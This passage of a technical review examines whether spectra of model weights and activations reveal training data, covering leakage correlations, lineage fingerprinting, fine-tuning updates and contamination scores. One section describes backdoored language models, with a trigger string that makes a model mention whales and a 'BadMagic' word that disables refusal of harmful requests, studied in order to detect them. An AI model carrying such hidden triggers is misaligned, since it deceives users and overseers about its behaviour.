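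Zou and colleagues found clearer traces of the data in individual layers. Both altered datasets made the exponents uneven across the deeper layers, mainly in the value projections, the matrices that determine what information one token passes to another. The unevenness largely disappeared after the repetition run returned to ordinary data, but it persisted after the rewriting run. The change in effective rank between checkpoints also responded more to the data than to the learning rate. These results are the study's best evidence that data has its own effect on a spectrum. But the researchers could recognise the effect only because they had a baseline run for comparison, and they had altered half of the training data, whereas a publisher's archive would be a much smaller change.

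Zou and colleagues' comparison of published models shows that a summary statistic can be the same for two models whose weights differ greatly. Alibaba developed Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model for images and text, from the text model Qwen3-4B-Base. In layers 2 to 20, its value projections differ from the base model's by 140% to 150% and have almost no correlation with them. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm would differ by about 141% (the square root of 2). Yet the share of matrices in the range is 69.05% for both models. Zou and colleagues interpret the difference in weights as deep changes to those layers, though reordering the units inside a layer could also produce it without affecting the spectrum.

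### Leaky models

Preen and Smith showed that a spectrum can track how leaky a model is without identifying its training data. They trained 44 networks on each of two datasets, one for each combination of eleven architectures, two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The architectures had one to eight hidden layers, with 512 to 4,096 units in each. The datasets were CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and Volkert, a table with 58,310 rows. They attacked every network with the likelihood-ratio method of Carlini and colleagues, using 64 shadow models.

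The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and compare how two measures order the networks. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data.

| Property of the network | Attack AUC, images | Attack AUC, table | True positives at 0.1% false positives, images | True positives at 0.1% false positives, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
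| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Exponent α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm (combines α with the size of the eigenvalues) | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank predicted the attack's overall success better than the generalisation gap did, and combining the two worked better still. When the researchers used the logarithm of the stable rank, the combination accounted for 82% of the variation in AUC for the images and 62% for the table. They fitted and scored these predictions on the same 44 networks, so the figures are probably too high.

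Preen and Smith also tried to identify high-risk networks, meaning those where the attack caught more than 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Performance at a low false positive rate is what matters for an accusation. Stable rank identified these networks with an AUC of 0.67 for the images and 0.29 for the table, which is worse than guessing because the relationship was reversed. The exponent α was more consistent, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74.

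Their remark that stable rank mainly acts as a proxy for capacity can be checked against the random-matrix baseline. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that a square random matrix with n rows has a stable rank of about n/4. Before training, a square layer 512 units wide therefore has a stable rank of about 128, and one 4,096 units wide has about 1,024. Larger networks can also memorise more, so stable rank and leakage could rise together without either causing the other. The publisher's auditor could at most use a quick spectral measure to judge whether a computationally intensive membership attack on the model is likely to be worth running.

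If stable rank is a proxy for size, the relationship should weaken among networks of the same size. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*. They split a network into a nonlinear part, which preserves the length of its input, and a final linear layer, whose singular values measure how strongly each internal direction affects the output. They trained 128 shadow networks with the same architecture, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and compared each network's final-layer spectrum with how much it leaked about its training images.

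Brown and colleagues found almost no relationship between the spectrum and attack AUC. The correlation was −0.15 for the smallest singular value, 0.12 for the ratio of the two largest, −0.08 for the effective rank and zero for the largest. The generalisation gap had a correlation of 0.60 with AUC across the same networks, so the networks differed in leakage but the spectrum did not track it. The researchers also changed the singular values deliberately by varying a training penalty on them over a 64-fold range, and the average AUC stayed between 0.640 and 0.644. They looked only at the final layer, so they did not rule out a signal elsewhere in the network, but the result fits the capacity explanation.

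The same spectrum did respond to a large change in the mix of training data. In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues kept all the images of one class and reduced the share they kept of the other classes from 64% to 0.5%. The final layer's smallest singular value fell from 1.29 to 0.50 for handwritten digits and from 0.64 to 0.40 for CIFAR-10. This suggests that a spectrum can support a claim about the kind of data a model was trained on when the difference is extreme. However, removing images also made the training set smaller and reduced the number of training steps. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, shorter training alone leaves the weaker modes unlearned, so it may partly explain the lower singular values.

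### Sorting language models by training regime

In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) tried to identify the training regime of published language models from their attention matrices, which record how strongly each token in a text draws on each of the others. These matrices depend on the input, so the auditor has to run some text through the model, but that text need not be the disputed data.

Noël treats a layer's attention matrix as a graph, with tokens as points and attention as the strength of the links between them. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W, where W holds the link strengths and the diagonal matrix D holds each token's total link strength. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L measures how well connected the graph is. For example, if four tokens form two pairs with no link between the pairs, this eigenvalue is zero.

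When Noël changed English sentences from the active to the passive voice, the eigenvalue in the third layer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from about 0.90 to 0.08. It barely changed in the other nine languages tested. Phi-3.5-mini showed the same pattern, but Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-4 did not. Noël attributes the drop to an abrupt shift in the training data from code to chat.

Noël sorted models by training regime using a different number, the smoothness index of an early layer. This index is an average of the Laplacian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the tokens' activations lies along each eigenvector. Two thresholds on the index sorted all nine models correctly.

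| Smoothness index | Supposed training regime | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Synthetic text, with an abrupt shift | Two from the Phi-3 family |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Multilingual | Four from the Qwen family |
| 1.0 and above | Ordinary human text | Three from the Llama and Mistral families |

Each model family falls entirely within one regime, so any property that differs between families could sort the models just as well. The members of a family usually share a developer, a basic architecture, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and much of their training data. Nine models from four families cannot show which of these the index detects. The tokenizer is a serious candidate, because Noël found that the main patterns in the graphs were more closely related to how finely the tokenizer cuts up a text than to the text's language.

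A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the index had nothing to do with training data and each of the four families had its own typical value, two thresholds could still separate the three regimes whenever Llama and Mistral were next to each other in the ordering. That would happen half the time by chance.

Noël fixed the thresholds and then tested four more base and chat models, all of which fell in the expected range. This shows that the index is fairly stable within a family. A model from a new family, Google's Gemma 2, scored 0.91, in the same range as the Qwen models, but that does not show that Google trained it similarly. The comparison within the Phi family is more informative because the developer stayed the same. But Noël compared the models as Microsoft released them, so other changes between versions could explain the collapse. Noël warns against treating the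 results as a general guarantee of attribution. A stronger test would train one architecture with one tokenizer on different kinds of data, as Zou and colleagues did for the exponent.

### Fingerprints of lineage

Weight spectra are much better at showing that one model descends from another. Developers sometimes fine-tune a public model and present it as their own work. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces GhostSpec, a method for detecting this even when the developer has disguised the weights. For example, the rescaling that leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged can also disguise the query and key matrices of an attention layer without changing its outputs, because the layer uses only their product. GhostSpec therefore computes the singular values of this product, and of a similar product of the value and output matrices, in every layer.

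It keeps the largest singular values and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. For example, 10, 6 and 2 become 1, 0.5 and 0, while 8, 3.5 and 2 become 1, 0.25 and 0. The mean squared difference is then 0.25²/3, or about 0.02. If one model has more layers than the other, an alignment step matches them up. A final formula turns the average difference into a score between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues tested 63 pairs of models. A disguised copy of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.976 against the original, as did Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. Llemma, a descendant specialised in mathematics, scored 0.953, while the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored zero. The method works because fine-tuning mostly preserves the large singular values. For the same reason, it is unsuited to detecting an archive that a developer added during fine-tuning. The Llemma team trained their model on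 a great deal of mathematical text, and its score barely changed.

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the exponent α instead. They estimate it for each of the seven types of matrix in every layer, then check whether it rises and falls across the layers in the same order in two models. They correctly matched 126 of 128 models (98.44%) to their base models, choosing from eight candidates. Most of the confusion was between two versions of Mistral-7B.

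Their scores are less reliable for deciding whether two models are related at all. They list Meta's original LLaMA-7B as unrelated to Llama-2-7B, but the pair scored 0.92 on their measure and 0.94 on GhostSpec. A true descendant of Llama-2-7B, from which the researchers had removed 30% of the weights, scored only 0.89 on their measure, so no single threshold would classify both pairs correctly. Choosing the nearest of eight bases avoids the need for a threshold, but the method always picks one of the eight, even if the real base is missing from the list.

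The high score for the two Meta models might reflect similar architecture, training methods or data. Zhang and colleagues did not try to separate these, so the score is not evidence of shared data. A low score would not show that two developers used different data either, because neither study tested models trained from different starting weights on the same dataset.

Lineage can still help the publisher indirectly. If a fingerprint shows that the disputed model descends from Pythia, the auditor can search Pythia's public training corpus for the archive. Finding it there would show that the archive contributed to the disputed model through its ancestor. The spectrum would only link the two models, and the evidence about the data would come from the corpus.

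### Directions that models share

All these methods face a further difficulty if models with the same architecture end up with similar leading directions whatever their training data. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models and argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that this happens. They take the same layer from many models, subtract the average weights, and find the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They then rebuild each model's layer from the average and a few of these shared directions, using coefficients specific to that model.

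They used just 16 directions in each layer for about 500 vision transformers, a common type of image model. When they rebuilt five further models from the same directions, average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%. They found a similar pattern in 500 sets of fine-tuning updates to Mistral-7B, each for a different task. If models trained on unrelated data share their leading directions, finding those directions in the disputed model is little evidence that it was trained on the archive.

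The evidence is weaker for models that developers trained independently. Much of the collection consists of fine-tuned models, and models that start from the same weights could easily stay similar for that reason alone. The best check is a set of nine image classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues describe as trained from scratch on different datasets. With shared directions, average accuracy was 77.91%, compared with 81.00% for the original models. The researchers leave separating the effects of individual factors to future work.

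Models that share a set of directions can still differ in their coefficients. For example, one model's layer might be five parts direction u and one part direction v, while another's is one part u and five parts v. The 500 Mistral updates perform different tasks, so their coefficients must contain information about what each one learned. Some information also lies outside the shared directions. In a group of five image classifiers, rebuilding the models from the shared directions lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for the satellite image classifier and by nearly ten for the classifier of cat and dog breeds.

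An auditor would therefore have to look for traces of the archive in the coefficients, or in the part of the weights that the shared directions don't capture. Either search requires enough models with the same architecture as the disputed one to establish what is normal. Kaushik and colleagues had hundreds of vision transformers, but a developer may have released only one or two large language models with a given architecture.

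## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many developers fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset. If the auditor also has the base model, they can subtract its weights from the disputed model's weights to get the weight update ΔW for each matrix. The subtraction removes what the base model learned earlier, so the auditor no longer has to guess how much of a spectrum comes from pretraining. Under plain gradient descent, ΔW is a weighted sum of outer products from the fine-tuning examples alone. But the subtraction also removes the evidence about earlier training, so ΔW will not show whether the archive was in the base model's training set.

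The auditor should decompose ΔW itself, because it is usually too small to show clearly in the spectrum of the full weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured seven public pairs of base and chat models, in which the updates were 1% to 13% of the size of the weights. Both the real updates and random updates of the same size changed the effective rank of the full weights by at most 0.5%. The leading directions of the full weights are also uninformative. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exchanged the leading 30 singular vectors between language models fine-tuned for different tasks, and performance hardly suffered.

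### Descent and rounding

Before decomposing ΔW, the auditor has to confirm that the disputed model descends from the supposed base. A simple test is the cosine similarity of the two models' weights, with each set treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Altaf found values of at least 0.99 for all seven pairs, but 0.20 to 0.60 for models specialised in code or mathematics, which had undergone much more additional training.

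Without this check, an auditor can get a convincing spectrum from the wrong base. Altaf subtracted the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model from the instruction-tuned version. The stable rank of the difference, as a share of full rank, was 0.077, compared with 0.336 for random matrices of the same shapes. That looks like an ordinary fine-tuning update, but the cosine similarity between the two models was 0.00, so they had not started from the same random weights. The real parent appears to be an intermediate checkpoint that the developers published separately. Its similarity to the instruction-tuned model was 0.995, and the stable rank of the update from it was 0.080 by the same measure.

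Two sibling checkpoints from exploratory training runs scored 0.991. The test can therefore rule out unrelated models but barely distinguishes a parent from its siblings, and here Altaf also relied on the developers' documentation. Subtracting a sibling instead of the parent would add the difference between two earlier training runs to ΔW. A true descendant can also have a low similarity if someone has renumbered its hidden units, and the auditor would then need a lineage fingerprint that ignores their order.

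Rounding can also corrupt the update. Developers often store weights in bf16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. The next value above 0.5 in this format is about 0.504, so if fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, the stored weight stays at 0.5. Altaf's early experiments kept the weights in bf16 throughout training. In those experiments, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured update was an artefact of rounding.

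To check whether rounding has erased small weight changes, the auditor can count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. Zeros made up about 1.5% to 3% of most chat models' updates, but 39% and 52% of the updates from OLMo's last two training stages. In those two stages, only 13% and 3% of the singular values were larger than rounding alone could produce. If a developer had trained only lightly on the archive, the stored weights might contain little of the change.

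### Why two measures of the same update disagree

The auditor next computes the singular values of ΔW and compares them with those of a random matrix of the same shape. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix with m rows and n columns has a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)². Each shape needs its own baseline because this value is a quarter of full rank for a square matrix but just over half for the 128 by 896 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba.

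Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and another small model, SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. Each run used about the same number of training tokens. The table gives averages over all attention and feed-forward matrices, as shares of full rank.

| Matrix | Qwen: singular values above 1% of the largest | Qwen: stable rank | SmolLM2: stable rank |
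|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 0.973 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Update from code | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Update from scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.436 | 0.354 |

The instruction update is at 97% of full rank if we count its singular values, which makes it look almost like noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both figures are correct, because the count ignores how far the largest singular value exceeds the rest. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1 has full rank by the count, since every value is above 1% of the largest. Its entropy effective rank is about 986, but its stable rank is (100 + 999)/100, or about 11.

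Fine-tuning updates have a similar shape, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. In Qwen's instruction update, the top direction accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for noise. Counting the singular values above a threshold also gives results that depend on the threshold, which is arbitrary. When the threshold is 1% of the largest value, the count for this update is 2% below the count for noise, but at 10% it is 18% below. Altaf recommends reporting any rank measure next to its value for noise, which would at least keep readers from taking "97% of full rank" to mean that fine-tuning changed the weights at random.

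But a value far below noise shows only that the update isn't random, and even the difference between the two unrelated OLMo models was far below noise. The auditor also needs to know what an update would look like if the developer had fine-tuned the same base on different data.

### How much the training data changes the spectrum

On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code were within 0.005 of each other, and Altaf could not distinguish the differences from variation between layers. The differences were clearer on SmolLM2. Repeating a run with another random seed and another sample of the same kind of data changed the stable rank by at most 0.0003, so the gaps between 0.020, 0.025 and 0.034 were real effects of the training setup.

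The length of training also affects the stable rank. Python files are long, so the code runs took fewer steps than the others for the same number of tokens. When Altaf trained on more code to match the number of steps in the instruction runs, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114 on Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 on SmolLM2. On Qwen, this increase was about five times the largest gap between the three datasets.

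The scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates in both models, although the model could learn little from it beyond word frequencies. Altaf tested whether those updates mainly pushed the model towards common words, but the leading directions of other updates did this too, and the greater concentration remains unexplained. A very low stable rank is therefore not reliable evidence that the model learned something distinctive.

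Altaf also trained the Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the better answer in each pair. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preference in a random half of them. On new pairs, the real model chose the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is close to guessing. The spectra of their updates were nearly identical, with stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055, even though only the real model had learned the preferences.

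### Estimating the number of training images

The singular values may be more useful for estimating how much data a developer used. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) did this for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update ΔW. If B has 32 columns, ΔW has at most 32 nonzero singular values. People often share these matrices as separate files, so the auditor may have the update without subtracting the base weights.

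Salama and colleagues fine-tuned example models on image sets of known sizes, using 15 collections of images. To estimate the set size for a new model, their method compares the singular values of each layer with those of the same layer in the examples and records the set size of the closest match. The estimate is the size recorded for the most layers. They tested the method on models trained on 35 other collections.

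| Possible set sizes | Average error | Average error using only the size of the update | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.36 images | 0.43 images | 69% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1.48 images | 1.56 images | 86% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 41.8 images | 68.6 images | 92% |

The last column can mislead because the method only had to choose among five or six sizes, and the larger sizes are further apart. In the middle columns, a single number per layer, the sum of its squared entries, does nearly as well for small sets. Most of the information for these sets is in the magnitude of the update, and the shape of the spectrum clearly improves the results only for the widest range.

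Smaller fine-tuning sets produced larger singular values, which Salama and colleagues attribute to faster overfitting. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the image in a one-image set was used far more often than any image in a fifty-image set. The spectrum may therefore reflect repetition as much as the number of images, and training for a fixed number of passes through the data might leave a different pattern.

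Accuracy on sets of up to 50 images was 86%, but it fell when the training settings changed. It dropped by about four points with random seeds, to 82% with a different batch size, and to 78% for models trained for 300 steps instead of 1,200. Randomly flipping images during training, a common way to add variety to a small dataset, lowered it to 60%. Accuracy stayed about the same across LoRA ranks, but Salama and colleagues had retrained their predictor for each rank. An auditor could do the same, because the rank can be read from the shape of the matrices, but may not know the other settings.

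Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of images and wouldn't identify them. One use the researchers suggest is helping a photo agency that charges by the number of images. The estimate could also contradict a developer who claims to have fine-tuned on ten licensed photographs, if the estimate from the weights is a thousand.

### The content is mostly in the directions

In an experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf separated the singular values of the post-training update from its directions. The base model solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the developer's chat version, which is the base plus the real update, solved 64.5%. When Altaf gave the base an update with the same singular values but random directions, the resulting model solved 5.8%. The singular values alone contained almost none of what the model had gained from post-training.

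Models fine-tuned from the same base normally keep their hidden units in the same order. Altaf could therefore compare whole updates by cosine similarity, which depends on both the singular values and the directions.

| Updates compared | Training examples in common (Qwen) | Similarity, Qwen | Similarity, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and code | None | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Two samples of Wikipedia | 1% | 0.080 | 0.329 |
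| Two samples of code | 6% | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Two samples of instructions | 19% | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Code, and a longer run on code | 97% | 0.448 | 0.676 |

Two updates from the same kind of text were at least 20 times as similar as one from Wikipedia and one from code, while the stable ranks had hardly differed on Qwen. This is good evidence that an update can support a claim about the kind of text a model was trained on, but weaker evidence that it can support a claim about the particular dataset. The two Wikipedia samples had almost no examples in common, so most of the similarity between their updates must have come from features that Wikipedia articles share. Similarity was highest where nearly all the shorter run's examples also appeared in the longer one, which may mean that particular examples also leave a trace. Confirming this would require varying the overlap while keeping the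 kind of text and the length of training fixed.

An auditor should not rely on the leading directions alone for this comparison. Altaf measured how far the 16 leading output directions of two updates overlap, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. On Qwen, the overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 for updates trained on the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds, compared with 0.04 for random directions. Updates evidently share some directions even when their training data differs. Yu and colleagues' finding that large updates can line up with the leading directions of the pretrained weights is a partial explanation.

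### Reading directions as topics

Training a matched model on the archive is expensive, so it would help if the auditor could interpret the directions of ΔW without one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed WeightWatch for this in *Watch the Weights*. They designed it mainly to detect hidden triggers and topics that a developer had tried to remove, but also used it to investigate what ordinary chat models had learned in fine-tuning.

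Each layer has two matrices that write its output into the activations passed to later layers. WeightWatch decomposes ΔW for each matrix and keeps the 20 leading left singular vectors, which are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through the fine-tuned model and measured the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. For every direction, they took the ten transcripts with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and had a language model summarise what they had in common in at most ten words. They then searched these summaries for topics.

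Zhong and Raghunathan used OLMo 7B as a test because its fine-tuning data is public. They sampled 3,000 examples from each of its two fine-tuning datasets, used a language model to label each example's topic, and compared these topics with the roughly 1,000 directions they had summarised.

| Topic | Share of the two datasets | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10% and 0.13% | 3 |
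| Emoji | 0.13% and 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideological content | 0.10% and 0.13% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97% and 1.27% | 3 |
| Politics | 1.74% to 3.74% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4.84% to 7.74% | 15 |

The number of directions is a poor guide to the amount of data. Political content was more than ten times as common as Midjourney prompts, but it produced no directions, while Midjourney prompts produced three. One possible reason is that the base model had already seen a lot of political writing, but may have had to learn the odd format of Midjourney prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on data does not always change a model's behaviour, and point out that OLMo solved only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems despite all the mathematics in its training data.

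The Midjourney result is also weaker than it looks. The 0.10% share is three of 3,000 examples, so the estimate is very rough. The method can find only topics that occur in the transcripts, and topics that are common there are more likely to appear in the summaries. A version of OLMo fine-tuned without Midjourney prompts would show how often Midjourney-related directions appear anyway. The publisher's auditor could add journal articles to the transcripts, but would need the same kind of control.

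Some models can be interpreted without transcripts. CLIP, for example, converts images and text into points in a shared space, so a direction inside it can be compared directly with the directions of words. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of flowers, pets or birds and decomposed the updates to its attention heads into singular vectors. For each vector, their procedure picks the closest phrase from a large vocabulary and subtracts the part that the phrase explains. It then picks another phrase that matches the remainder and is related to those already chosen. A vector for "red apple" can thus receive both "red" and "apple".

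A language model then judged the phrases relevant to the fine-tuning dataset for most singular vectors, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The flower update gave phrases such as "alpine flowers", and the pet update gave "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", a breed of cat. Applying the same measure to mismatched pairs, such as the pet update and the topic of flowers, would show how often the judge called unrelated phrases relevant. The three topics are also far apart, and each filled a whole fine-tuning dataset. The phrase "english bulldog" would not show the owner of a collection of dog photographs whether the developer had used that collection or another.

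### What control models reveal

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested readings of this kind on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, with control models trained on the same prompts. They fine-tuned the model to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In one case, the string «DEPLOY-7» made the model mention whales. A fifth of the training instructions contained the trigger and had answers that mentioned whales. The control model was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with ordinary answers.

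They converted the leading output directions of ΔW into ranked lists of words, using the base model's own output layer. When they applied this layer directly, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th in a vocabulary of 72,558. This approach ignores how later layers transform a direction. When they corrected for this using the average effect of small changes in one layer on the final layer, "whale" came first. No method ranked whale-related words highly for the control model, so their high ranking reflected the answers that only the backdoored model had learned.

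The controls changed the interpretation of two other results. Petrowitsch and colleagues had also trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". The leading directions pointed to refusal words. For the LoRA version, this did not show that the backdoor had been detected, because the same words ranked just as highly for the control model, which had also been trained on refusals.

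In the update to a matrix that reads a layer's activations, the right singular vectors come from training inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also searched the vocabulary for tokens that match these vectors. In some models, the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked as high in the controls, where it had no special effect, so a high rank was not evidence of a backdoor.

The second failure is partly useful to an auditor, because the control's weights revealed that it had trained on prompts containing the trigger, even though its behaviour did not. But the trigger was a rare string that appeared in a large share of a small training set. Ordinary words in the publisher's articles would not stand out in the same way, since any fine-tune on academic prose would also change how the model processes them. The input directions are most likely to help when the archive contains something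 unusual and frequent, such as a house citation format.

### Searching for text that fits the update

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared candidate texts with the whole update, ΔW, without decomposing it. They looked for texts that would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned one. For each text in a large pool, they computed the final-layer gradient, which gives the step that training on the text would cause. Their method, SELECT, adds texts one at a time so that the combined step points as closely as possible along ΔW. Because gradients change during training, they also computed them at artificial checkpoints between the two models.

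One experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 10,000 news articles to sort them into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model supplied the topic labels. A new model trained on that selection sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for a random selection and 88% for the original training set. Choosing the 1,000 passages that individually matched ΔW best gave only 48%, because they were too similar to each other. For a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the selection lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

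The selected passages were good substitutes for the training data, but none of the Wikipedia passages had been in the news dataset. Morris and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between the selected and the real texts. It was 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for a random selection. In a separate check of the measure, a selection made up entirely of real training examples scored 0.685. For the Llama model, the distance fell only from 1.331 to 1.329, despite the large improvement in perplexity. A text can therefore fit the update very well without being much like anything the developer used.

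The researchers also mixed real training examples into the pool, varying their share from about 10% to 90%. As the share rose, the selections came closer to the real dataset and produced better models. The researchers conclude that someone might be able to locate leaked training data this way. Some of the improvement is automatic, though, because any selection from a pool with more real examples will tend to include more of them. The publisher would need to know how often SELECT picks a real training example over a similar text that the developer never used.

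SELECT also assumes that the auditor knows the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The method worked best when the disputed model had been trained with plain gradient descent, in which ΔW is a sum of gradients. With AdamW, which rescales the gradients and shrinks the weights, perplexity rose from 1.97 to 2.44. This was still much better than the 3.42 from random selection, so the signal does not depend on one optimiser.

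An auditor could adapt the method to the publisher's dispute by computing gradients for the archive and for held-out articles from the same publisher. If the developer had trained on the archive, the archive's gradients should align more closely with ΔW than those of the held-out articles. Morris and colleagues did not run this comparison, so its error rate is unknown.

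## Running the disputed data through the model

An auditor who has both the model and the disputed archive can run each article through the model and record the activations. These activations show how the model responds to the disputed articles, whereas a weight matrix combines the effects of all the training data. Activations also vary with an article's text, whether or not the model was trained on it, so the auditor also records them for a held-out set from the same publisher and looks for a difference between the two sets that the texts themselves don't explain.

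### Two matrices with the same eigenvalues

The auditor first picks a layer and reduces each article to one vector, usually the activations at its last token or the average over all its tokens. Stacking these vectors gives a table X with a row for each article and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the auditor can form two matrices. The covariance matrix, XᵀX/n for n articles, describes how the units vary together. The similarity matrix, XXᵀ/n, contains the inner product of each pair of articles' vectors, divided by n.

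XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If XᵀXv = λv, then multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv), so Xv is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with the same eigenvalue. The four activations in the first worked example were (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their inner products form a matrix with rows (18, −18, 0, 0), (−18, 18, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 2). Its eigenvalues are 36, 4, 0 and 0, and dividing the nonzero ones by the number of inputs, four, gives 9 and 1, as before.

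With 700 articles and a layer of 4,096 units, the auditor can work with a 700 by 700 similarity matrix without losing any of the spectrum. It also makes models easier to compare, because rotating or renumbering the units leaves it unchanged, so the auditor doesn't have to match up the units first. The link to the covariance matrix holds only for similarities built from inner products. A matrix based on distances between articles generally has different eigenvalues.

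The archive and the held-out set should contain the same number of articles. In the earlier example of pure noise in 1,024 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.25 with 4,096 samples but would be about 4 with 1,024 samples. An auditor who compared a small archive with a large held-out set would therefore find a difference even if the activations contained no information.

A spectral difference between two sets of equal size doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on one of them, because unfamiliar inputs also change the spectrum. Ettori and *EigenTrack* (2025) both use such changes to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the publisher's held-out articles are newer than the archive, their spectrum could differ because their subjects are new to the model.

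No study appears to identify a training set from the eigenvalues of activations alone. Related results use other properties of the activations, and the closest one compares whole similarity matrices before and after a little extra training.

### The Kernel Divergence Score

Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, wanted to measure how much of a test set had leaked into a language model's training data. They reasoned that fine-tuning a model on text it has already learned should change its activations less than fine-tuning it on new text. This fits the way error signals shrink as a model learns. Their Kernel Divergence Score takes five steps:

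1. Run every record through the model, take its final-layer activations as a vector z, and scale the vector to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of records, Φᵢⱼ = exp(−γ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²). This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls.
3. Fine-tune the model on the records, going through them once.
4. Compute the similarities again, giving Φ′.
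5. Combine the two matrices into the score S = −(1/E) Σ |Φᵢⱼ ln(Φᵢⱼ/Φ′ᵢⱼ)|, where E is the square root of the sum of all the entries of Φ.

When γ is 1, each term in the sum is a pair's original similarity multiplied by the change in the pair's squared distance. Suppose the model has already trained on records A and B but not on C, and fine-tuning mostly moves C's representation.

| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Similarity before | Term in the sum |
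|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.819 | 0.041 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.607 | 0.182 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.368 | 0.110 |

Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the terms add up to 0.667. The entries of Φ, including three ones on the diagonal, add up to 6.586, so E is 2.566 and the score is −0.26. If the model had trained on C too, and every distance had changed by only 0.05, the score would be −0.07. A score closer to zero therefore indicates that more of the dataset was in the training data. C's distances to A and to B changed by the same amount, but the pair A and C affects the score more because those records were more alike to begin with.

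### What a correlation of 0.99 means

Choi and colleagues tested the score with the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on three benchmarks whose records are labeled "seen" or "unseen". They built mixtures with 21 different shares of seen records, from none to all, and measured the rank correlation between the share and the score. They did the same for simpler scores based on the model's outputs.

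| Score | WikiMIA | BookMIA | ArxivTection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Divergence Score | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
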